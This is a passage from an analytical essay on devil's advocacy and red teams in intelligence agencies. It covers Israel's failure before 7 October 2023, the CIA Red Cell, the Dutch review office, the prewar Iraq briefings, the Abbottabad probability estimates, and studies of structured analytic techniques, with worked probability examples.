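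The officer wrote that his notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, but even if they did, that does not show who read them. Major General Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, presumably heard the argument on 27 September, because the debate took place before him. The Times of Israel describes no reply from him or from anyone else.

The historian Bar-Joseph recounts in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures") that military intelligence had sent the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, four other warnings earlier that year, in letters between March and July. They argued that Israel's internal conflict over judicial reform was weakening its power to deter enemies. In July the head of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, telephoned Netanyahu to give him what he called a strategic warning of war. These warnings were sincere and came from the top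 of the intelligence services. Yet military intelligence did not apply them to Gaza, where it still believed that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one.

### Why nothing changed

The Israeli army published parts of its own inquiries in early 2025. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) summarises the findings on the Military Intelligence Directorate. The directorate believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. There was evidence against these beliefs even in the last hours before Hamas attacked, but officers did not use it to question their assumptions.

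Bar-Joseph distinguishes three beliefs behind the failure. Netanyahu thought it was in Israel's interest for Hamas to keep ruling Gaza, as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority. The army and the intelligence services thought Israel had deterred Hamas. They also thought their secret sources would reveal an attack in time if Hamas decided to launch one. This third belief made the unit's warnings easy to set aside, because even someone who found them persuasive could wait for a clearer signal.

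On the night of 6 October, intelligence officers found a plausible explanation for each of five warning signs, mostly that similar things had happened before, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) adds the newly cleared details that dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, rocket and anti-tank units moved, and Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, went into an emergency shelter. Shin Bet had planted Israeli SIM cards with Hamas to warn of an attack. A former head of military intelligence, whom Bar-Joseph quotes, likened them to a red button whose flashing means war.

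*The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs what the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did that night. At 3:20 a.m. an aide told him that all intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in its normal routine. Halevi wrote at the top of a page, "Do not think this is nothing," and tried to imagine what Hamas might be planning. He thought of a sea landing and a raid through a known tunnel, and asked for reinforcements at both places. On the call that followed, the head of Southern Command reported that everyone put the chance of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero. The orders sent out were mainly to avoid visible moves, because these might have shown Hamas that Israel was watching the SIM cards.

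Halevi argued against the consensus by himself, but it helped only a little because he could imagine only small attacks. "We did not even imagine such a scenario," a military official told journalists when the army released its findings, according to the German broadcaster DW. None of the five people on Halevi's call had the job of arguing that a large attack was coming. But an advocate who repeated September's argument would have told Halevi only what he already suspected, that Hamas might be planning something. To change the orders, the advocate would have had to describe an invasion and point to evidence that Hamas had prepared one.

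### What an obligatory warning is worth

Disagreement is not evidence in itself when a role requires it, and this matters a lot for rare events. Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 periods and an attack follows 20 of them, or 2 percent. An analyst who is free to agree or disagree warns before 12 of the attacks (60 percent) and in 49 of the 980 quiet periods (5 percent). When this analyst warns, the chance of an attack is 12 in 61, or about 20 percent. A unit that must always argue that an attack is coming warns all 1,000 times, so the chance of an attack after its warning is still 2 percent.

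If an alert costs one-twentieth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. Unlike the unit's warning, the free analyst's warning justifies an alert before anyone has heard the reasons for it.

A real unit chooses its subjects, so it falls between these two. If it warns before 60 percent of attacks and in 40 percent of quiet periods, its warning raises the chance of an attack from 2 percent to only about 3 percent. Readers need to know how often the unit raises false alarms. The notes from Israel's unit in September 2023 should have alarmed people if it had rarely warned about Hamas before, but readers were right to ask for more evidence if it had made the same case every autumn. The unit's head may well have believed what he wrote, but readers could not tell this from the paper, because his job required him to write it.

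Evidence keeps its value even when it comes from a permanent devil's advocate. Suppose Hamas rehearses a border crossing before 80 percent of its attacks and in 10 percent of quiet periods. News of a rehearsal then raises the chance of an attack from 2 to 14 percent, whoever reports it, as long as the 2 percent estimate was made without that news.

The reader needs to know how the unit found the evidence. If an advocate checks 20 independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet periods, at least one will give a false alarm in 88 percent of quiet periods. The reader therefore learns almost nothing from an advocate who reports only the alarming result, and can judge the evidence better if the advocate lists all 20.

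The same arithmetic applies to the officers who explained away five signs one at a time. If each sign was twice as likely before an attack as in a quiet period, one sign alone would raise a 2 percent chance to about 4 percent, which is easy to dismiss. Five independent signs would raise it to about 40 percent. The real signs were not independent, because a Hamas exercise could have produced several of them at once. But even if all five together were only as strong as two independent signs, the chance would be about 7.5 percent, enough to justify an alert in the example above.

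### Whether the unit or its readers failed

Israel's devil's advocate unit had existed for about fifty years, but the intelligence directorate still went into October 2023 with a nearly uniform view of Hamas. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), Hanauer and Connell conclude that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions. Bar-Joseph writes that the mechanisms for checking and doubting judgments failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. Intelligence scholars have long pointed out that a devil's advocate is usually wrong, so listening to one becomes a ritual.

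The unit's argument also seems to have left out the best evidence. In 2018 and again in 2022, Israel had obtained a version of a Hamas plan, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall, to overrun the army's Gaza Division and seize towns in the south. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, and she sent more warnings over the following weeks. After meeting with her, the Gaza Division prepared a document warning of a large invasion in which Hamas meant to take up to 250 hostages. In an email that Hanauer and Connell quote, sent shortly before the attack, she wrote that Hamas had already trained forces to carry out the plan.

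Amos Malka, a former head of military intelligence, says these warnings never reached the top of the directorate or the political leaders. The "Different Opinion" procedure was supposed to carry a warning like the sergeant's upwards, but it evidently did not. The unit had access to the leadership but, at least in the passages quoted, based its argument on diplomacy rather than the sergeant's evidence. If it had collected dissent from below, as Wilson proposed in 1975, it might have brought that evidence to the leadership.

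There is more evidence that the readers were at fault. The sergeant's dissent also failed, although it was sincere, specific and backed by observation. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary", as Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*. He argues in court files that the army is punishing him for wider failures, according to Ganot (2026) in *'Targeted killing'*. There is some support for that defence. Channel 12 reported that Haliva had seen the Jericho Wall plan, so he probably knew both the plan and the unit's argument by the end of September 2023. Haliva reportedly said later that he would have taken the signs of 6 October for a drill.

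Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on leaders. Civilian leaders had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and military and intelligence leaders would not give up their assumptions. Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that psychological and organisational explanations miss the role of politicians, whose priorities and worldview help determine whether they challenge what intelligence officers tell them. Netanyahu's policy depended on Hamas preferring governing to fighting, so anyone who wrote a note arguing the opposite was asking readers to reconsider the policy as well as the forecast.

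It is less clear whether better arguments could have filled the gap. According to Israel National News, a committee that reviewed the failure found that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of what the army already had could have prompted an alert. Yossi Kuperwasser's *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm") agrees, blaming a deeply rooted misconception of Hamas. Bar-Joseph thinks that 2023, unlike 1973, was also a severe failure of collection. Military intelligence had stopped recruiting agents in Gaza more than a decade earlier, it disbanded its open-source unit in 2021, and Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies some time before the attack. To the extent that Bar-Joseph is right, a devil's advocate should spend less time on arguments and more on asking which sources would show that the consensus was wrong. According to Roll,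 Southern Command's intelligence officer complained in May 2023 that Unit 8200 was giving Gaza too little attention, but nobody corrected the problem.

On balance, the readers' failure explains more, because they dismissed good evidence from people whose job did not require them to dissent. The unit's failure was narrower, since it warned the right people in time but gave them a general thesis that they had reason to discount. Its earlier record would also be hard to judge, because a warning that prevents an attack can look wrong. Some reports say that Hamas planned an attack on the eve of Passover in April 2023 and called it off after noticing changes in Israel's deployment. The army apparently counted that episode as a false alarm, which would have made the next warning less credible.

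### The CIA's Red Cell

Washington created a permanent devil's advocate only after another surprise, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, ordered the CIA's head of analysis to set up a "red cell" that would think unconventionally about any relevant subject. The cell was running within days. The Defense Intelligence Agency also created a devil's advocate post.

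The Red Cell meant its papers to provoke thought and did not present them as authoritative assessments. In March 2003, a week before the invasion of Iraq, it wrote about how the United States might exploit a proposal for Saddam Hussein to go into exile. That report is numbered 107, so if the cell numbered its reports in order, it had written about six a month.

This design partly answers the intelligence officer who asked in 1974 what a policymaker was supposed to do with an artificial view. Readers who know that a paper is a provocation do not have to decide whether the CIA believes it. They can use it to look for a missed possibility or safely set it aside, because the official assessment has not changed.

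The cell was a small unit outside the main analytic offices, and it worked on selected subjects. This is close to the kind of challenger that managers were most willing to accept in 1974, when the staff study found that they preferred the options with the least effect. The cell's survival is therefore weak evidence of its influence. Better evidence would be assessments that analysts revised after reading its papers, and a check on whether the revisions improved them.

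### The Dutch office

The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service set up a devil's advocate in 2008 with a different task. The office reviews finished reports to test their logic and consistency rather than to prove them wrong. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021) describe its development in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*. Claver gives more detail in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, which he signs as the service's Devil's Advocate.

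The office is small, sees all the service's information and reports to the director. In its early years it did dozens of reviews a year, often adding scenario exercises, contrarian analyses or competing hypotheses. Its staff keep a written record and discuss each report with the analysts who wrote the original. Claver stresses that the purpose is to learn, not to punish, and he warns of "contrarian fatigue" among colleagues who hear too many objections.

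The Dutch office's criticism is informative because the office may also conclude that a report is sound. Suppose it objects to 60 percent of badly reasoned reports and 15 percent of well-reasoned ones. An objection is then four times as likely when the reasoning is bad, so a director who had put the chance of bad reasoning at 20 percent should raise it to 50 percent after an objection. Israel's unit could get the same benefit by sometimes reporting that it had looked for a good case against the consensus and found none.

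The Dutch office's work soon spread beyond reviews. It examined how much the service relied on information from foreign allies and whether its analytic methods worked, and it helped train staff. From 2012, as budgets tightened, it designed a system for matching money to intelligence needs, using a "quantification matrix" and feedback from customers. Some departments came to see the office as an arm of management rather than a source of second opinions from colleagues, and Claver credits senior leaders with protecting it. More recently, it has begun to examine data, models and algorithms, because errors in software that has sorted very large amounts of data are hard to find by reading a finished report.

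This breadth probably helped the office survive, because a director has daily uses for a unit that can report where money is going. But it also moved the office further from its original job of questioning particular judgments, and gave analysts a reason to be guarded with a reviewer whose findings might affect their budget.

Claver believes the office has made the service's work more credible and resilient. He is well placed to know how the office operates, but he is judging his own office and gives no figures on whether reports became more accurate. Customer feedback doesn't measure accuracy, because customers can be satisfied with a report that later proves wrong. The service could test this by randomly choosing which draft reports the office reviews, then scoring the forecasts in the reviewed and unreviewed reports once the outcomes are known.

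## Alternative estimates before the Iraq war and the bin Laden raid

In 2002 and again in 2011, American leaders heard an alternative view while deciding whether to use force. In 2002, Pentagon staff reexamined the evidence on Iraq and al-Qaeda and reached a conclusion that strengthened the case for invading Iraq. In 2011, a red team questioned whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and the president had to decide how much weight to give its doubts.

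### The Pentagon's second look at Iraq and al-Qaeda

In January 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, asked the Pentagon's policy office about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The office, which Douglas Feith headed, used intelligence but was not an intelligence agency. It first answered that there seemed to be "few direct links" and some stronger indirect ones.

The most detailed account of what followed is *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), in which the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy defends the work. The Washington Times (2007) names Eric Edelman, who by then held Feith's job, as the author. By this account, an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) noticed a line about bin Laden receiving training from an Iraqi service in a 1998 CIA report. She asked military intelligence officers to circulate the underlying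 reports to all the agencies. A senior analyst told her that this would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz", and nobody circulated them. If her note of the conversation is accurate, he was judging the reports partly by who would use them.

In July Wolfowitz told his special assistant to prepare a briefing for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The assistant, the DIA analyst and one other officer were to reread the agencies' reports without assuming that Iraq's secular rulers and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. This was reasonable, because reviewing the same evidence without one assumption is much like a key assumptions check.

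The staff concluded more than their method could support. On one slide they asked what each side would want from a relationship, and underneath they wrote "Intelligence indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship." The policy office later pointed out that the slide's title was only a hypothetical question, but the answer was stated as fact. The exercise could show only that the evidence was compatible with cooperation if both sides were willing, not that they had cooperated.

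The staff also argued that Iraq and al-Qaeda would have kept any relationship secret. Secrecy is a good reason not to give missing evidence much weight, but it is not evidence of a relationship. Suppose a policymaker starts with a 20 percent chance that the two are cooperating. Suppose also that the agencies would find no solid proof 80 percent of the time if the two were cooperating and 95 percent of the time if they were not, with false reports accounting for the other 5 percent. When the agencies find no solid proof, the chance of cooperation falls to 17 percent. Better secrecy would make the fall smaller, but it could never raise the chance above 20 percent.

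### Three versions of one briefing

Rumsfeld heard the briefing on 8 August and had the staff give it to CIA director George Tenet. Wolfowitz wrote to the staff that the goal was to "scrub one another's arguments" rather than reach a consensus. He suggested a session in which each side would make its case.

The agencies examined the arguments. According to testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), a senior DIA analyst went through the 26 points in a memo behind the briefing and disagreed with more than half. Tenet heard the briefing on 15 August and called it useful, but he later told investigators that he had disagreed with it and was politely ending the meeting. On 20 August the policy staff met the agencies' analysts and pointed out reports that finished papers had left out. The CIA made some changes and,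 by the inspector general's account, offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes. The DIA analyst who was attending as a policy employee declined to write any because of that role.

On 16 September the staff gave the briefing to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. It included a slide on "fundamental problems" in the agencies' work, which the staff had removed for Tenet. Feith said he had left it out because its critical tone might have distracted from the discussion with Tenet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon report debunks prewar Iraq-Al Qaeda connection* quotes the slide's criticism of "consistent underestimation" of how much Iraq and al Qaeda would want to hide a relationship. Tenet did not learn about the White House briefing until about two years later.

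The staff also changed the wording of their most serious finding for each audience. They told Rumsfeld there was "one indication" that Iraq had coordinated with al-Qaeda on the attacks of 11 September 2001. They told Tenet there was "one possible indication", and the White House that there were "some indications of possible" coordination. Tenet, whose analysts were best placed to check the claim, arguably got the most cautious version.

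The claim was based on a Czech report that Mohammed Atta, the lead hijacker, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. All three versions listed this meeting under "known" contacts, although a CIA paper in June had described the reporting as contradictory.

### The inspector general's finding and the reply

In February 2007 Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, reported that the work was legal and authorised. He still called it "inappropriate" because the office had not clearly shown where it differed from the agencies' consensus and had presented some of its work as intelligence. He did not judge which side was right about Iraq. He told the senators that alternative analysis could be useful, but that someone who knows of a serious disagreement should show leaders both sides.

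People drew very different lessons from this. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Senate committee, called the report a "devastating condemnation". The department's own news summary, *IG Report* (2007), began with the finding that the work was legal and authorised. According to Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence*, Feith thought it "bizarre" to call authorised work inappropriate.

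The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy replied that this was a draft critique, not an intelligence assessment, and that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had ordered it. Everyone who heard it already had the agencies' reports and could see that it differed from them. The office thought the inspector general had exaggerated the difference, because Tenet himself had told Congress in October 2002 that there was "solid reporting of senior level contacts" going back a decade. It also warned that officials would ask fewer hard questions if they had to set out the agencies' consensus each time.

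The point about Tenet has some force, since the agencies did not deny that there had been contact. But contacts are much less than a mature relationship, and the CIA and DIA "disavowed" that description, according to a passage of the inspector general's report quoted by the Office of Senator Carl Levin (2007). The agencies had also already searched hard for links. *Iraqi Support for Terrorism* (2003) describes how the CIA's counterterrorism centre was deliberately aggressive in drawing connections, and how its June 2002 paper came out without the agreement of the CIA's more cautious regional analysts. In a critique sent to Rumsfeld, Feith's office wrote that the CIA's interpretation in the June paper "ought to be ignored". The Pentagon briefing therefore went further in a direction that part of the CIA had already explored.

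Hadley and Libby must have known the CIA was more doubtful, but they had less reason to know that an analyst had checked the 26 underlying points and rejected more than half of them. Gimble's staff interviewed neither man, so he could not show what they knew. One slide listing the disputed points would have ensured that they knew about them, and it would hardly have discouraged anyone from asking hard questions.

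Marking the work as a draft did not control how people used it. In November 2003 a magazine published a leaked memo from Feith's office on the same subject. Vice President Dick Cheney soon recommended the article as the "best source of information" and described the memo as an assessment. The CIA's Red Cell reduced this risk by presenting its papers as provocations.

The policy staff's questions did some good. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that policymakers' questions had made analysts go back to reports they had overlooked, and had improved the CIA's papers. Gimble thought the changes were minor. The staff's work helped analysts, who could check it, but misled leaders, who heard it without the rebuttal. Captured documents and interrogations later confirmed that Saddam Hussein's government had not been cooperating directly with al-Qaeda, according to a Washington Post story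 relayed by In These Times' *Declassified DoD Report Confirms No Iraq-al Qaeda Link Before War*.

### The weapons estimate

The claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction got much less scrutiny of this kind. The agencies judged in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The WMD Commission interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials and traced how the agencies had reached each judgment. In 2005 it concluded that analysts had faced too little challenge, had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions, and had in effect demanded proof that he had no weapons.

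The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. But these were objections to parts of the nuclear case, and no agency argued that Iraq had already got rid of its chemical and biological weapons.

Wolfowitz's method would have suited this question. A small team could have reread the reports on the assumption that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in the 1990s but could not or would not prove it. Nobody with Wolfowitz's authority seems to have asked for this. Leaders who wanted to act against Iraq had an obvious reason to question the estimate that it had only weak links to al-Qaeda, but much less reason to question the estimate that it had weapons.

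Selective challenge of this kind causes errors even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a threat does not exist, and any competent team has a 20 percent chance of reporting that it does. A leader who asks for a second, independent opinion whenever the first team finds no threat, and accepts the second answer, gets a false alarm 36 percent of the time (20 percent from the first team, plus 20 percent of the remaining 80). If the threat is real and teams miss it equally often, the same habit cuts misses from 20 percent to 4 percent. That may be a good trade when misses are much worse than false alarms, but the leader should know about it and will not learn of it from the second team's report.

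The analysts could have gone unchallenged even if nobody pressured them. Senator James Inhofe told the 2007 hearing that the commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee had each unanimously found no such pressure. A strong opposing case might have changed little, because the sceptics would have had the same thin evidence as everyone else. They might have made the agencies less certain without reversing their judgment, and leaders could then have ignored the added doubt. Pfiffner argues that officials presented sketchy and ambiguous intelligence on Iraq with unwarranted certainty.

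### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director in 2011, had taken part in the debate over Iraq's weapons, and the experience had made him wary of concluding too much from partial information. When the government was deciding whether to raid the compound in Abbottabad, he compared the two cases.

The CIA had found the compound by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's former courier. Nobody had identified bin Laden there, and much of the evidence also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. Officials went over the question in about 40 intelligence reviews. A red team was told to read the evidence sceptically.

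*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) takes the reported figures from books by journalists. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish*, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was at the compound as high as 95 percent. Morell said 60 percent, most people seemed to be at about 80, and some were as low as 40 or even 30. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest figure to the red team. The economist John Kay gives similar numbers in *The Point Of Probabilities*, but they probably come from the same accounts and so do not confirm them.

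President Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this estimate was too low. They argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number for making a decision. If a leader thinks 40 percent and 80 percent are equally plausible, the leader should act as if the chance were 60 percent. Using a lower number out of caution confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. The leader should instead apply caution when deciding what to do, for example by asking whether a failed raid would be worse than letting bin Laden escape.

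The president could get from the reported estimates to 50 percent only by giving the lowest one a lot of weight. If he weighted the 60, 80 and 95 percent estimates equally, the 40 percent estimate would need almost three-quarters of the total weight. Friedman told a radio interviewer that the president had given most weight to the least credible estimates (WUSF (2014)). He and Zeckhauser suggest that the president may have done this out of caution, or from a common habit of saying "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated.

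The president may also have distrusted the whole group. His advisers were all looking at the same evidence, and the same agencies had been confidently wrong about Iraq. If he thought they were generally overconfident, he had a reason to choose a probability below their average, although he would have needed their past record to know how far below.

### Pooling assigned and sincere estimates

The simplest way to combine several probabilities is to average them. The result depends a lot on which ones go in.

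| Estimates included (percent) | Average |
|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80, 95 | 69 |
| 60, 80, 95 (without the red team) | 78 |
| 60, 80 (without the red team or the team leader) | 70 |
| Ten people: seven at 80 and one each at 40, 60 and 95 | 76 |

Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate the 69 percent as an illustration and say that the red team's number should count for less, because the team's instructions biased it downwards. In the second row, that number has no weight. An average is useful when each number reflects what somebody believes after looking at the evidence. An assigned sceptic's number will be low whatever the evidence is, so including it lowers the average by roughly the same amount every time. This makes the group less accurate whenever its sincere members are well calibrated.

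The sceptic's arguments are different, because a real flaw in the evidence affects everyone who relied on it. In the bin Laden case, the courier had reportedly told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". Suppose the analysts judged this remark four times as likely if bin Laden was in the compound than if he wasn't, and the red team then showed that the courier could easily have meant somebody else, so that twice as likely would be fairer. Everyone who relied on the remark should then halve their odds that bin Laden was there. An estimate of 60 percent (odds of 3 to 2) falls to 43 percent, 80 percent falls to 67, and 95 percent falls to 90. The average falls from 78 to 67 percent.

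This is close to the 69 percent that came from averaging in the red team's number. But averaging lowers the estimate even if the red team finds nothing wrong, while a group that responds to the arguments stays at 78 percent unless they give it a reason to go lower. The group also has to avoid counting the same flaw twice. If Morell was at 60 percent because he already doubted the phone call, he should not lower his estimate again.

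Leaving out the red team's estimate of 40 percent would be a mistake if it was sincere. People told to look for weaknesses may afterwards give an honest estimate, and it could be better than those of colleagues who have spent months on the case. The published figures do not show whether the red team believed 40 percent or considered it the lowest figure it could defend. If it was the lowest defensible figure, it was mildly reassuring, because people trying to discredit the case could not justify a lower one. A leader can avoid this confusion by asking the red team for its strongest argument, and then asking each member privately what they believe.

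Sincere estimates can be slanted too. The CIA team leader had helped to build the case, and some colleagues suspected him of seeing only what supported it. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that he may have deliberately given a high estimate because he expected others to give low ones. If a leader discards only the sceptic's number, the average rises to 78 percent, but if he also discards the enthusiast's, it stays close to the original. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that the analysts judge one another's credibility, or appoint a colleague to do it, and give the president one combined number. That would have spared him a job his advisers could do better, although he would still have needed to hear the red team's objections.

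Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said that this was true of Abbottabad, where people differed mostly because of their past experience. When people have seen different evidence, the average can be badly wrong. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35 percent, but if the two clues are independent, someone who knew both should estimate about 84 percent.

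A red team can also help a leader decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to say how much an estimate might change as new information arrives. Suppose the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70 percent, and that within a month there is a 35 percent chance of confirming it, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Waiting is then much more useful than if every source had been exhausted, although bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave. A red team that has worked out what a drug dealer's house would look like is well placed to suggest what to check next.

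### Hindsight and memory

Bin Laden was in the compound, and US forces killed him there in May 2011. With the outcome known, the team leader's 95 percent gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025 and the red team's 40 percent gets 0.36. If the house had belonged to a drug dealer, their scores would have been 0.90 and 0.16, and people would now cite the red team as a model. One outcome can't show which of them was better calibrated. The raid's success also doesn't show that the president combined the estimates well. He went ahead believing the odds were even, so he would probably also have gone ahead at 69 or 78 percent, and his mistake, if it was one, may not have affected the decision.

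The numbers are uncertain because they come from people who talked to journalists after a famous success and had reasons to remember their own part in it kindly. Whether the lowest estimate was 30 or 40 percent matters little, since using 30 would only lower the average of the four estimates from 69 to 66 percent. A more important gap is that the accounts do not record how the red team arrived at its figure, or whether anyone changed their mind after hearing its objections.

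The evidence on Iraq includes slides and memos from 2002, which nobody could rewrite to fit later events. But Gimble had no record of what the staff said while presenting the slides, and most of the people explaining them in 2007 were defending or attacking the decision to go to war.

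## Reviews of intelligence reports and surveys of analysts

After the failure over Iraq's weapons, US agencies taught structured analytic techniques much more widely. By 2014 the DIA was training all its new analysts in four of them, and Marine Corps intelligence had developed a set of 28. A few researchers have studied whether the techniques changed the routine reports that most analysts work on.

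### RAND's review of 63 reports

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) describe a pilot study for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read three batches of finished reports.

| Batch | Reports | Reports using a technique | Techniques used |
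|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "What If?" analysis, indicators |
| Random DIA and CIA papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Scenarios here describe several ways a situation could develop. In all, 18 of the 63 reports (29 percent) visibly used a technique. The share among all intelligence reports was probably lower, because the researchers mostly chose longer papers, where they expected to find more techniques.

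The reviewers judged the reports against the tradecraft standards in the 2007 version of Directive 203. They relied on their own opinion, published no scores, and knew which reports used a technique. They did not check whether the reports' judgments were accurate.

Reports that used a technique covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. They did clearly better on the standard for alternative analysis, and somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at arguing logically. The two kinds of report differed little on other standards. For example, few of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were. Reports without a technique tended to predict a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue, and many did not question the assumptions behind it.

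One CIA assessment shows what a technique can add. The analysts took a widely shared judgment and identified four assumptions it depended on. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what information was missing, and asked what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that an assumption had once been true but no longer was.

The main comparison is partly circular, though, because ten of the 18 reports used scenarios, and a scenario paper covers several outcomes by definition. None of the 18 visibly used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or a devil's advocate, so the review provides no direct evidence about either. The researchers also sorted the reports inconsistently. They counted one National Intelligence Council paper as using no technique although it discussed alternative scenarios, apparently because it did not explain where the scenarios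 came from. Most of the scenario papers in the third batch did not explain this either, but the researchers counted them as using a technique.

A more reliable finding is that 45 of the 63 reports showed no sign of a technique, about ten years after Congress called for alternative analysis.

### What readers could not see

Many of the reports that used analytic techniques were hard to check. Readers of scenario papers often could not tell whether the scenarios came from a structured method or somebody's intuition, or which experts had taken part. One paper described scenarios from a foreign government's point of view without making clear whether that government was considering them or the analysts had imagined them. Some papers described indicators so generally that the indicators would probably have been hard to detect or measure.

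The Team A/Team B paper had a more serious gap. It developed two opposing views of a country's political future without making clear whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise. Artner and colleagues wanted the paper to clarify this and, if the disagreement was real, to include which view most analysts held and whether particular offices favoured one side.

They also doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow several lines of reasoning without a clear conclusion. They suggested a separate series of internal papers, for which analysts would get as much credit as for ordinary reports. Internal papers would suit techniques meant to correct analysts' blind spots, but a minister would not learn about a real minority view from them.

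All the reports that used a technique dealt mainly with how events might develop. None used one to answer a factual question about the past or present, such as whether Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002. The review therefore cannot show whether the techniques help with the kind of question that led to their wider use.

### Official evaluation since 2016

In 2014, none of the agencies contacted by RAND's researchers routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or how the techniques affected their work. Agencies evaluated samples of finished reports for quality, but they did not look specifically at techniques or try to assess accuracy.

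No agency appears to have published an evaluation of the techniques since then, and the agencies did not fund a continuation of RAND's study. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has evaluated hundreds of reports, which the National Intelligence University (2024) describes as part of the office's duty to grade them against the tradecraft standards. The U.S. Code lists what these reviews should check, but the list does not include whether the judgments proved correct. Outsiders also cannot easily examine the grading. The document describing the office's rating scale did not appear to be public when van Gelder (2019) criticised the scale in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*.

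### Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts

RAND's researchers could see only the techniques that appeared in finished reports. For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart asked analysts directly. He surveyed 80 people at one US intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. He also interviewed five intelligence experts. One in three analysts reported never using the techniques.

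Analysts with training were more likely to use the techniques (p = 0.001, Cramér's V = 0.41), and so were analysts who thought them valuable (p = 0.049, V = 0.23). The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. If half the analysts had training and two-thirds of all analysts used the techniques, a V of 0.41 would mean that about 86 percent of trained analysts used them, compared with about 47 percent of the others.

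Coulthart found no significant association between use of the techniques and time pressure (p = 0.74). This is surprising, because almost everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming, especially for reports with short deadlines. But 80 people are too few to rule out an effect. If half of them worked under heavy pressure, a survey of this size would fail about half the time to detect a real 20-percentage-point gap in use. Analysts at one agency may also all be busy, which would make any effect of pressure hard to see.

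In RAND's sample, 23 of the 29 CIA assessments used no technique, even though they were the agency's longest form of current intelligence. This gives some support to the view that deadlines are not the only reason analysts don't use techniques. Advocates also argue that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues have to edit and agree on the text.

The association with training does not show that more training would increase use. Analysts who already like the techniques may sign up for courses, and managers may train the people whose jobs require the techniques. Eleven analysts from the European Union's intelligence centre who answered a similar questionnaire made little use of the techniques, although most had received some training.

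### The evidence on 12 techniques

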